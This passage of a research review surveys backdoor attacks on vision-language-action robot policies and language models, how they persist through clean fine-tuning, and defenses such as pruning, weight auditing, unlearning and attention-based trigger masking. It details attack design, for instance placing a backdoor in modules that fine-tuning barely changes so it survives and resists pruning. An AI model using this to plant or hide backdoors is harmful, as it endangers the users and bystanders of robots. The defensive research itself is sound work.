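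*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, separates two influences on the outcome. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's own penalty, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's behavior. A small step of clean training, of size $\eta$, changes it to roughly

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_c\cdot g_b$$

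where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the clean and backdoor gradients. The first term is the backdoor's strength before the step. The second depends on whether the clean step happens to help or hurt it. If the gradients point in conflicting directions, $g_c\cdot g_b$ is negative and the backdoor gets weaker.

The average cosines reported earlier for VLA models, −0.4 and −0.10, suggest that clean training works slightly against a backdoor, but both come from the attacker's training, not from a user's later fine-tuning. The clean gradient also tends to shrink as the policy fits the user's demonstrations, so continued training has less and less effect on the backdoor.

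Results outside robotics vary widely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested 17 language models with text triggers, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time after one pass of further training on clean data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) used a particular person's voice as the trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded at most 2.3% of the time in Whisper, a speech-recognition model. In Qwen2.5-3B, on one of the same datasets, the success rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

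### One attack, two results

*BadVLA* tests whether its backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers planted the backdoor while training OpenVLA on one LIBERO suite, then trained the policy further on another. Across the 12 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 71.2% to 100%, averaging 93%.

Even the 71.2% reflects lost clean success, which the paper's formula also penalizes, rather than a weaker trigger. That score came from a policy moved from LIBERO-Long to LIBERO-Goal, where clean success was 70.0% against a baseline of 98.3%. The ratio of the two is 71.2%, so the robot must have failed every triggered rollout. The same calculation accounts for every other shortfall among the 12.

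Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, got a very different result when they tested BadVLA as a rival to their own attack, INFUSE. After clean fine-tuning, BadVLA's average success rate was 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on $\pi_{0.5}$. The tests differed in several ways:

| | *BadVLA*'s own test | Zhou, Wei and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used when planting the backdoor | One LIBERO suite | LIBERO-90, a separate set of 90 tasks |
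| User's fine-tuning data | Another LIBERO suite | Each of the four suites |
| Attacker's influence on fine-tuning | Unclear | None |
| BadVLA's success on OpenVLA afterwards | 71–100% | 23–42% |

The vision part of the network may explain much of the gap. BadVLA's second phase trains on clean data with the vision part frozen. If the researchers kept it frozen during the later fine-tuning too, they only repeated a step that the backdoor was built to survive. The paper doesn't say whether they did. Zhou, Wei and colleagues object that BadVLA relies on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. An independent user might also train the vision part, which could disturb the separation between clean and triggered features that the attack needs.

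The trigger may also have differed. Clean success rates in *BadVLA*'s test match those for its pixel block, which suggests that the test used that block as the trigger. The block looks the same every time, whereas INFUSE's triggers are objects such as a blue mug. Zhou, Wei and colleagues also had little reason to tune BadVLA for a setting it wasn't designed for.

### Putting the backdoor where training changes little

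INFUSE, an attack by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, puts a backdoor only in the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. When they fine-tuned a clean model on several datasets, the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output actions and read joint positions.

The table shows attack success after clean fine-tuning, using *BadVLA*'s formula:

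| Model and setting | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated WidowX arm | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because even the normal policy completed only 29.3% of its real-world tasks. INFUSE's best real-world result, 88.9% for putting an object in a box, came from a drop in task success from 18% to 2%.

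The researchers planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA to test whether location affected its survival. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the backdoor was in the stable parts, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. These rates don't show how strong each backdoor was before fine-tuning. The part that outputs actions can respond to a mug only if the rest of the network passes along information about it, so a backdoor confined to that part may have been weak from the start.

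Location alone can't explain whether a backdoor survives further training. On OpenVLA, BadVLA trains its trigger response into the projector, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues count among the stable parts, but the response still faded in their test. INFUSE also teaches the model specific wrong actions, which BadVLA does not. Training on new tasks might teach a policy to cope with the unfamiliar features that BadVLA relies on, but nobody has tested this.

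Another group has reproduced INFUSE's persistence. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack on OpenVLA in *TrustVLA*, a paper mainly about a runtime defense. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, the robot failed all 500 triggered rollouts before clean fine-tuning and all 500 after it. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned robot succeeded about 98% of the time on both.

### A partial loss in a targeted attack

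Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on clean data. Their attack has to make the robot carry out a whole task, so it could be easier to disrupt.

| Clean fine-tuning | Clean success | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

Some of this decline is probably general clumsiness, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A rough way to separate the two effects is to assume that clumsiness lowers both success rates in the same proportion. After 5,000 steps, clumsiness alone would then have reduced the attack to

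$$86.4\%\times\frac{90.2}{95.2}\approx 81.9\%$$

The calculation predicts a rate of 85.9% after 1,000 steps of clean training, and the actual rate was 8.5 points lower. The gap was the same after 5,000 steps. If the calculation's assumption holds, the first 1,000 steps did all the damage to the backdoor itself, and the next 4,000 only made the robot worse at everything. The two gaps match partly by luck, since each figure comes from 500 rollouts, but the match fits the idea that clean training soon stops weakening the backdoor.

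### Removing units that stay quiet

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed removing the backdoor's neurons instead of waiting for training to change them. The user runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and deletes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy starts to fall. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should be among the first deleted.

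The same idea explains why fine-tuning can fail. In the networks they tested, a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input also gets a gradient of zero, so clean training never changes its weights. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards. The table shows attack success on three classifiers:

| Classifier | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
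| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone removed the face-recognition backdoor, so quiet neurons can't be the whole story.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons as the normal behavior. When the face network was attacked this way, pruning cut its accuracy below 23% before stopping the attack. But fine-tuning on clean data changes neurons that normal inputs activate, so it can weaken a backdoor that shares them. Combining pruning with fine-tuning lowered attack success to 0% for faces, 0% for digits and 37% for traffic signs.

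INFUSE seems to resist both fine-tuning and pruning. It puts the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes but that are active in normal tasks, which makes them hard to prune. The second version of Chen and colleagues' attack looks more vulnerable to pruning because it puts the backdoor in neurons that normal tasks barely use.

On VLA models, fine-pruning did far more harm than on classifiers. Fu and colleagues report these results, some from incomplete runs:

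| Backdoored policy | Clean success | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| INFUSE, Spatial | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| INFUSE, Object | 77 of 179 | 0 of 149 |
| INFUSE, Goal | 1 of 83 | 0 of 92 |
| INFUSE, Long | 0 of 66 | 0 of 70 |
| BadVLA, Spatial (approximate version of the defense) | 1 of 144 | 0 of 151 |

If a policy fails at every task, we can't tell whether its backdoor is gone. Only the LIBERO-Object policy avoided this problem. The robot could still do 43% of its tasks without the trigger in view but none with it, so the backdoor apparently remained after the robot had lost more than half of its ability.

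Gentler pruning did not remove the backdoor in *State Backdoor*, where attack success stayed above 90% with up to 10% of neurons pruned. However, that paper describes fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, rather than those with low activation, and its trigger is the robot's own state instead of an object. In the classifiers, the backdoors failed only after Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had removed 68–82% of the neurons in one late layer, but accuracy had hardly changed by then. A robot arm may tolerate less damage than a classifier because it needs accurate movements for hundreds of steps, while a classifier only needs to score the right label highest.

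Wang and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and pruning weakened the simplest version of the TrojanRobot backdoor without reducing the system's normal performance. That version sits in a small separate model, not in a policy that controls movement. In the versions that use a large model through an online service, the user has no weights to fine-tune or prune.

### Resetting the weights that changed most

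If the user has a clean copy of the original model, comparing the two sets of weights might show where the attacker worked. Weight auditing ranks the model's modules by how far they have moved from the clean copy and resets those that moved most. Fu and colleagues reset the top 20%. They measured what remained of each attack as the share of the robot's trigger-free success that the trigger took away:

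| Suite | BadVLA's remaining effect | INFUSE's remaining effect | Clean success with INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | 20.9% | 97.6% |
| Object | 100% | 37.3% | 98.0% |
| Goal | 100% | 98.9% | 92.6% |
| Long | 99.6% | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| Average | 99.9% | 60.1% | 94.4% |

Auditing had almost no effect on BadVLA. This may be because most of the attack's training happens in its second, clean phase, so the largest weight changes could be unrelated to the backdoor.

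The 60.1% average for INFUSE combines very different results. After the reset, the robot completed 77.2% of its triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial but only 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal. Each suite had its own round of clean fine-tuning, which may have changed which modules ranked highest.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also tested auditing against INFUSE and found 90.4% attack success after resetting 20% of modules. They used *BadVLA*'s formula, but applying it to Fu and colleagues' results, with Zhou, Wei and colleagues' baselines, still gives about 58%, so the formula doesn't explain the disagreement. The two groups may have divided the model into modules differently or reset different ones.

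Both tests gave the defender a clean copy of the model for comparison, which many users lack. Someone who downloads a supposedly improved OpenVLA can compare it with the official release. But if the original release carries the backdoor, as in INFUSE's scenario, there may be no clean copy. Comparing the model before and after the user's own fine-tuning would reveal only the user's changes.

Weight comparisons have worked better on language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes software that uses a clean reference to find the vocabulary token that stands out most in the suspect weights, then edits the weights to suppress it. This lowered average attack success from 100% to 14%, and in 14 of the 17 models it brought attack success below 10% with little harm to normal performance. The method searches a language model's fixed vocabulary, but no such list exists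 for the objects a robot's camera might see.

### Compressing the image or adding noise

Changing the camera image before the policy sees it takes less work than changing the weights. JPEG compression discards fine detail and random noise obscures it, so both can disrupt triggers that depend on exact pixel values. Fu and colleagues tested heavy versions of each against both attacks, and the robot still failed every triggered rollout in all four suites. Noise also lowered clean success on LIBERO-Long to 85.0%, from 94.0% with BadVLA's policy and 92.6% with INFUSE's.

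The attackers' own tests gave similar results. With the same settings, *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 97.7% under compression and 94.1% under noise, and the shortfalls again match lost clean success. Zhou, Wei and colleagues report 87.5% and 91.5% for INFUSE. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack fell somewhat more under much milder changes, from 86.4% to 75.2% with compression and to 72.6% with blur. Their object has an optimized surface pattern, so their attack may depend more on fine detail.

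A mug is still recognizable in a poor photograph. Any change to the image strong enough to hide the mug would probably also hide the soup can the robot is supposed to pick up.

### What a user can infer if the behavior fades

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether fine-tuning has weakened a backdoor. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, OpenVLA policies backdoored with INFUSE completed 95.0% of rollouts without the trigger, compared with 96.4% for normal policies.

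A user who has found the trigger, perhaps after an incident, can measure how much further training or pruning weakens the backdoor. But a robot can still be dangerous when the attack success rate is low. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' test on LIBERO-Spatial, fine-tuning weakened BadVLA but left it with an attack success rate of 41.8%. The robot completed 92.4% of rollouts without the trigger and 54.0% with it, while the trigger lowered a normal policy's completion rate by less than one percentage point.

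For a targeted attack, it also helps to record where the arm goes first. If it still moves toward the trigger object but drops it, fine-tuning may have damaged the grasp without removing the redirection. Measuring the robot's success rate without the trigger at the same time helps show whether it has become clumsier in general.

A result in one setting does not carry over to another. On $\pi_{0.5}$, BadVLA's success rate after fine-tuning was 29.1% on LIBERO-Object and 72.5% on LIBERO-Goal. Even if the trigger has no effect in 30 rollouts of one task, it could still work about 10% of the time in that task, and far more often in others. A user who knows the trigger can train on demonstrations that include it, which is more direct than hoping that the weights drift enough to remove the behavior.

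## Can the behavior be unlearned?

In simulation, a backdoored policy can unlearn its response to a trigger if the defender can show it that trigger. The evidence is weaker for a defender who has only examples of the bad behavior, because nobody appears to have tried the available methods on a planted trigger. If the defender knows nothing about the trigger, the closest evidence comes from language models, and it is mixed.

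Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses one behavior and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew when privacy laws gave people a right to have their data deleted, as *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains. In privacy cases, the model's owner knows exactly which data to remove, and the ideal solution is to retrain without it. Poisoning is harder to undo because a defender often finds only some of the poisoned data, as Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024), and a model retrained on the remaining data can learn the trigger again.

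### Pairing the trigger with the right movement

A backdoored policy can still perform its task when the trigger is absent. Policy self-distillation, a method in *TMT*, uses this ability to correct the policy without new human demonstrations or a clean copy of the model.

The researchers start with two copies of the backdoored policy, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that they train. They also run two copies of each simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the clean scene and chooses a chunk of movements, and the software carries out those movements in both scenes. This produces pairs of images from the same moment of the same task, one with the trigger and one without. The student then learns to output the teacher's clean-scene movements for both images:

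$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ is the student, $u$ is the instruction, and $o$ and $\tilde o$ are the robot's observations without and with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behavior. The second replaces the attacker's behavior with the proper movement. Zhan and colleagues used similar pairs for the opposite purpose, to make an agent respond only when the trigger object was present.

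The table shows how often the robot completed its instructed task on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, before and after self-distillation:

| Attack | Trigger | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | Toxic-label box | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | Red dot and the word "carefully" | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

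After training, the robots succeeded at the proper task almost as often with the trigger as without it, so they had not swapped the attacker's behavior for some other failure. But of the triggers, only the box is a physical object in the scene, and *TMT* calls the results preliminary.

The method needs scenes that contain the trigger. These are easy to make in a simulator once the defender knows the object. On a real robot, someone would have to add the object and replay the teacher's movements, or edit the object into recorded images. *TMT* tested its detector on a real arm but self-distillation only in simulation. It also reports no test with a box of another size, which matters because GoBA's policies can be very sensitive to the trigger's size.

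The student also learns what counts as correct behavior from the teacher. If the supposedly clean scenes contained a second trigger that nobody had noticed, the student would learn to copy the attacker's response to it. If the second trigger never appeared during training, the penalty would not discourage that response.

### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a backdoor by arithmetic. Their method, TBAR, begins by making the backdoor stronger. They train the backdoored model a little further on triggered images with the attacker's labels, and record how the weights change. That change is an estimate of the "backdoor direction", which they then subtract from the original backdoored weights:

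$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau$$

Here, $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. The researchers choose $\alpha$ by trying different values on validation data. The subtraction leaves normal behavior intact only if the backdoor and the normal tasks occupy largely separate directions in the weights. The researchers' measurements on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggest that the directions are largely separate.

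In tests of three kinds of trigger on each of three image datasets, attack success fell from 91–100% to below 2% in all nine cases, while the models kept about 95–99% of their accuracy. In a larger test with image captions, TBAR used 1,500 triggered examples and lowered the success of a patch trigger from 84.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. CleanCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples, left attack success at 4.1% and accuracy at 51.4%.

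Subtracting a backdoor direction found in one model can also weaken the backdoor in another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took directions from models trained on ImageNet and subtracted them from models with the same trigger but different training data. This cut the attack success rate to about 5% or less, even when the trigger led to a different label in the second model. If robot policies behaved the same way, one laboratory could work out the correction for a known trigger and share it with others that had started from the same open model.

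No one appears to have tried TBAR on a robot policy. It might work on the vision part, since it also worked on DINO, a relative of one of OpenVLA's two image encoders. But GoBA's poisoned demonstrations teach the policy to grasp and carry a box. Training further on them would strengthen general grasping skills along with the backdoor, so subtracting the resulting weight change might make the robot clumsier. BadVLA poses a different problem because it has no particular wrong movement to use as the attacker's label.

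### Forgetting a behavior from examples

After an incident, a user may have recordings of what the robot did wrong but not know what triggered it. Two methods for VLA models start from such recordings.

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, ask the user for three sets of data. The forget set shows the unwanted behavior, the retain set shows behavior to keep, and the boundary set contains scenes that look like the unwanted ones but need no change. The method edits the vision encoder first, then the projector, and finally the upper layers of the language model. Within each part it picks the layers that matter most for the unwanted behavior, and trains small added sets of weights there to minimize

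$$L_{\text{keep}}+a\,L_{\text{features}}-b\,L_{\text{error}}-c\,L_{\text{distance}}$$

The first two terms keep the policy's outputs and visual features close to those of the original policy on data outside the forget set. Training increases the other two terms because they have minus signs. $L_{\text{error}}$ is the error in reproducing the unwanted actions, and $L_{\text{distance}}$ is the distance from the original policy's outputs on the forget set. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each term counts.

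The researchers tried to make OpenVLA forget selected behaviors from Open X-Embodiment recordings. In other tests, they targeted responses to certain instructions in a pushing task and to blue objects. None of these behaviors was a planted backdoor. The paper labels one test condition "triggered", but this refers to instructions that call for the unwanted behavior or contradict the scene.

The table compares VLA-Forget with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization on the Open X-Embodiment data. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted actions instead of lowering it. Negative preference optimization treats those actions as choices to avoid.

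| | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | VLA-Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Retention score | 60 | 88 | 91 |
| Accuracy lost on unwanted actions | 89 points | 83 points | 88 points |
| Accuracy lost on actions to keep | 45 points | 23 points | 21 points |
| Task success | 40% | 74% | 78% |
| Safety violations | 5% | 8% | 5% |

VLA-Forget gives the best balance, but the policy still lost 21 percentage points of accuracy on actions it was supposed to keep. Ranjan and Polyzou give no task success rate for the original policy to compare with the 78%, so it is unclear how much unlearning affected the robot's normal work.

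The unwanted behavior was stored in more than one part of the model. Editing only the vision encoder left safety violations at 12%, and editing only the language model left them at 8%. The behavior could also return when the model's weights were compressed, which many users do to save memory. Compression to four bits raised violations from 5% to 8% after VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% after gradient ascent. Users should therefore test the policy in the compressed form that the robot will run.

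*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower target, state hallucination, in which the robot acts as if something had happened that hasn't. For example, the gripper closes without grasping the object, but the arm still moves to the destination and the gripper opens.

To find the source, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set (here 100 out of 4,096). They look for features that are more active in hallucinated failures than in successes or other failures, and for features that mark clean successes. These features belong to regions of the image, such as the gripper or the target object. They select five region-feature pairs of each kind and train the policy to minimize

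$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{(r,j)\in\mathcal F} z_{r,j}^2\Big]-\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{(r,j)\in\mathcal R} z_{r,j}\Big]$$

where $z_{r,j}$ is the activity of feature $j$ in region $r$, and $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal R$ are the sets to suppress and strengthen.

| | Original | Gradient ascent | Sparse-feature unlearning |
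|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus: hallucinated | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus: task success | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa: hallucinated | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa: task success | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

On average, hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5% of rollouts. The policies kept 89% of their previously good behavior, counting both successful rollouts and individual steps without hallucination. In 50 rollouts on a real Franka arm across both models, the share of clean successes rose by 20 percentage points.

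This experiment didn't involve a planted trigger either. A user with recordings of triggered rollouts could look for features that are active only in those rollouts, and a bright, unusual object might give a clearer signal than a failed grasp. But a third of rollouts still contained the unwanted behavior after unlearning, and a backdoor that worked that often would be enough for an attacker.

VLA-Forget has another weakness against backdoors. If the forget set shows the arm fetching the toxic-label box and the retain set contains only scenes without the box, training discourages the policy from fetching the box but includes no examples of what it should do instead when the box is in view.

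### When the trigger causes a different mistake

Gradient ascent suffers most from this weakness. In a token-predicting policy, the model gives each possible output $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, derive what gradient ascent does to these scores. For a small step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the scores, with $y^*$ as the attacker's output, the changes are

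$$\Delta z_{y^*}=-\eta\,(1-p_{y^*}),\qquad \Delta z_k=+\eta\,p_k\quad (k\neq y^*)$$

The attacker's output becomes less likely and the next most likely output gains the most probability, but nothing favors the correct output. The trigger still controls the model but now causes a different error, which Chapagain and colleagues, following earlier work, call trigger shifting.

Robot policies may be especially prone to this because neighboring action bins, as in OpenVLA, can mean almost the same movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger leads the policy to assign a 90% probability to the attacker's bin, 8% to the bin next to it and 0.1% to the correct bin. The first unlearning step then raises the neighboring bin's score 80 times as much as the correct bin's. The robot could stop performing the attacker's exact action and still move toward the box.

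Chapagain and colleagues studied text classifiers, where an ordinary attack success rate can hide the problem. In one test, a certain sentence structure made a Llama 2 model label negative film reviews as positive. After negative preference optimization, only 6.0% of triggered negative reviews came out as positive, which looks like a success. Yet the model labeled just 66.9% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model retrained on clean data. If half the reviews were positive, the model must have called about 60% of those negative. (The 66.9% averages three very uneven training runs.)

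One proposed method trains the model to give the same output, and form nearly the same internal representation, with and without the trigger. This is the principle behind policy self-distillation. In the test with film reviews, accuracy on triggered reviews came within 0.4 percentage points of the retrained model's, although the model trained with this method still classified 20.0% of triggered negative reviews as positive. The sentence structure used as the trigger makes reviews harder to classify, so ranking the two methods by attack success rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

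The method outperformed the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 comparisons. Its worst result was with a Mistral model sorting news articles, where accuracy on inputs containing the trigger was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The researchers estimated the trigger from examples flagged by an automatic filter, so the filter's mistakes could explain part of the gap.

For a robot, the corresponding measure is how often it completes the instructed task with the trigger in view, compared with a clean policy in the same scene. If a user counts only how often the arm picks up the box, a policy that now freezes or knocks over the soup will appear to have unlearned the behavior.

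### Does unlearning undo poisoning at all?

According to Abdelraheem and colleagues, Pawelczyk and colleagues found in 2024 that leading unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, failed to remove the effects of data poisoning. But when Abdelraheem and colleagues later used gradient ascent on a large CLIP model with known triggers, the success rate of four different attacks fell from nearly 100% to at most 0.02%, and accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. They suggest that larger models keep separate tasks in more separate directions, which makes it easier to remove one without harming the rest.

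On CLIP, gradient ascent matched TBAR after one or two passes through the data, but further passes often caused accuracy to collapse. It did much worse on robot policies, leaving OpenVLA unable to complete any rollouts in the hallucination experiment.

Unlearning may not work even when the owner knows which data was poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers, assuming the owner had already identified the poisoned examples, and the results still varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting. An owner who has found every poisoned demonstration and has enough computing power can still retrain the policy without them.

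### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

A defender can reconstruct the trigger from the model and then unlearn the reconstruction. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this on CLIP using DECREE, an existing search method. On a smaller model, this cut the real triggers' success rate to below 1% for three attacks, though accuracy fell by up to six percentage points. On a larger model, one trigger still worked 15.3% of the time. A fourth attack, BadCLIP, evades DECREE's search, so they had no reconstructed trigger to unlearn.

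The reconstruction doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly. As the researchers subtracted more of the estimated direction, the real trigger kept getting weaker even after the reconstructed one had stopped working. They therefore kept subtracting for about ten more steps, as long as accuracy stayed above a set minimum.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for image classifiers. The researchers searched backdoored models for alternative triggers, which are patterns that the attacker never used but that set off the same behavior. They trained the models to give the correct labels when those patterns were present. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, attack success stayed above 95% for three kinds of backdoor. The paper attributes this to backdoors responding to a range of internal features, so suppressing one pattern leaves others that work. TBAR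 may have done better because it used a larger model or because it subtracted a direction instead of relabeling, but neither paper compares the two methods. For robots, the question arises only if someone finds a way to reconstruct a trigger object from a policy.

Removing one backdoor may also weaken others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models. Each model had up to eight usable backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three rare words. The triggers made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, change to upper or lower case, or print a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger, then tested the others.

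On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Similar training without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, and in the same Llama model they still worked almost every time after other types were removed.

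Transfer depended on how similar the internal changes were. The researchers compared how each removal shifted the model's activity with the shift from removing the target backdoor directly. The closer the match, the weaker the target became, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

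Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. They came closest to testing this on the Gaperon models, which acquired French and German backdoors during their original training. The researchers added other backdoors later, and removing the lower-case one weakened the French and German ones in the larger model. But nearly all the triggers were three odd words in a row, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor barely affected the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one.

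The equivalent for a robot policy would be to plant responses to, say, a mug and a cube, and then train the policy to ignore both. Nobody appears to have tried this. Planting the responses might be necessary because self-distillation gives almost no penalty to a policy that already ignores the mug, so the policy would learn little. The training seems unlikely to extend to an attacker's box, because GoBA's triggers were so specific.

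Even for a known trigger, a test of the repaired policy covers only the objects and conditions the tester tries. In simulation, BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase often worked without the object meant to accompany it. A user who discovered only the object could train the policy to ignore it and see the robot finish every task with the object on the table, but the phrase could still trigger the backdoor.

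## What does a trigger change inside the network?

In the backdoored policies that researchers have looked inside, a trigger draws the network's attention and changes its measured uncertainty across the whole image. Two defenses use such signs to find the trigger in the camera image and paint over it, and the robot then usually does its intended task. Both defenses work only once the trigger is in view. No one appears to have found a planted trigger in a robot policy by studying the network before the trigger appeared.

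### Attention and layers

A VLA model passes its visual tokens and the words of the instruction through a stack of layers, 32 of them in OpenVLA's language model. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much comes from each one. If $A^{(l)}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in layer $l$, then the average attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ tokens is

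$$I^{(l)}(j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A^{(l)}_{ij}$$

The vision encoder, which comes before the language model, has its own attention layers. A patch that receives a lot of attention passes on a lot of information, but later layers may not use it. An attention map alone therefore can't show what determines the robot's movement.

*When Attention Betrays* compares a vision encoder's attention maps for images with and without a trigger. The maps look alike in the early layers, but in the later layers attention moves from the object the robot should handle to the trigger. The clean demonstrations in a backdoored policy's training data already explain why it performs well on clean images, though the paper attributes this to the similarity in the early layers.

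The evidence for this shift is a few example maps, with no count of how often it happens. It fits the maps that Zhou and colleagues made for GoBA, where attention for the word "soup" moved to the packet of cookies. The timing seems to depend on the attack, though. When Fu and colleagues examined backdoored OpenVLA policies, attention to the trigger peaked in the middle layers with INFUSE and was concentrated in the middle and late layers with BadVLA. (Fu also worked on *When Attention Betrays*, so the two papers are not independent.)

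### Erasing patches that stand out

The defense in *When Attention Betrays*, called Bera, looks for image patches that are both unusual and heavily attended. The user first runs the policy on clean tasks and collects the final vectors of the visual tokens from about a fifth of the successful rollouts. From these, Bera calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. It then scores every token $b_j$ of a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

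$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean vectors vary little. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and 400 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. Tokens that score above a set threshold count as outliers.

At every layer from the middle of the network onward, the attention filter then sorts the image tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive and keeps the group that receives the most. Bera treats a token as part of a trigger only if it is an outlier and falls in the top group in at least one of these layers. Bera uses six groups to match the arm's six joints, although groups of image tokens have no obvious connection with joints.

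Finally, Bera masks the suspicious patches, and a separate network fills them in from the rest of the image. That network was trained on the user's images with 5–25% of the patches hidden at random. The policy acts on the rebuilt image, and its weights stay the same.

The researchers tested Bera on real robots with two backdoored models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. The robots had to grasp a can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands. The trigger was a checkerboard picture that filled 10% of the camera's view, and an attack counted as successful if the arm made a prescribed unsafe movement, such as hitting a teddy bear. The table averages results over the four tasks, with 30 trials each. It also includes DeDe, the most effective of the six older methods tested, which masks random parts of the image and reconstructs them.

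| Model | Defense | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| OpenVLA | DeDe | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| OpenVLA | Bera | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | None | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| DexGraspVLA | DeDe | 80.8% | 39.2% |
| DexGraspVLA | Bera | 85.8% | 8.3% |

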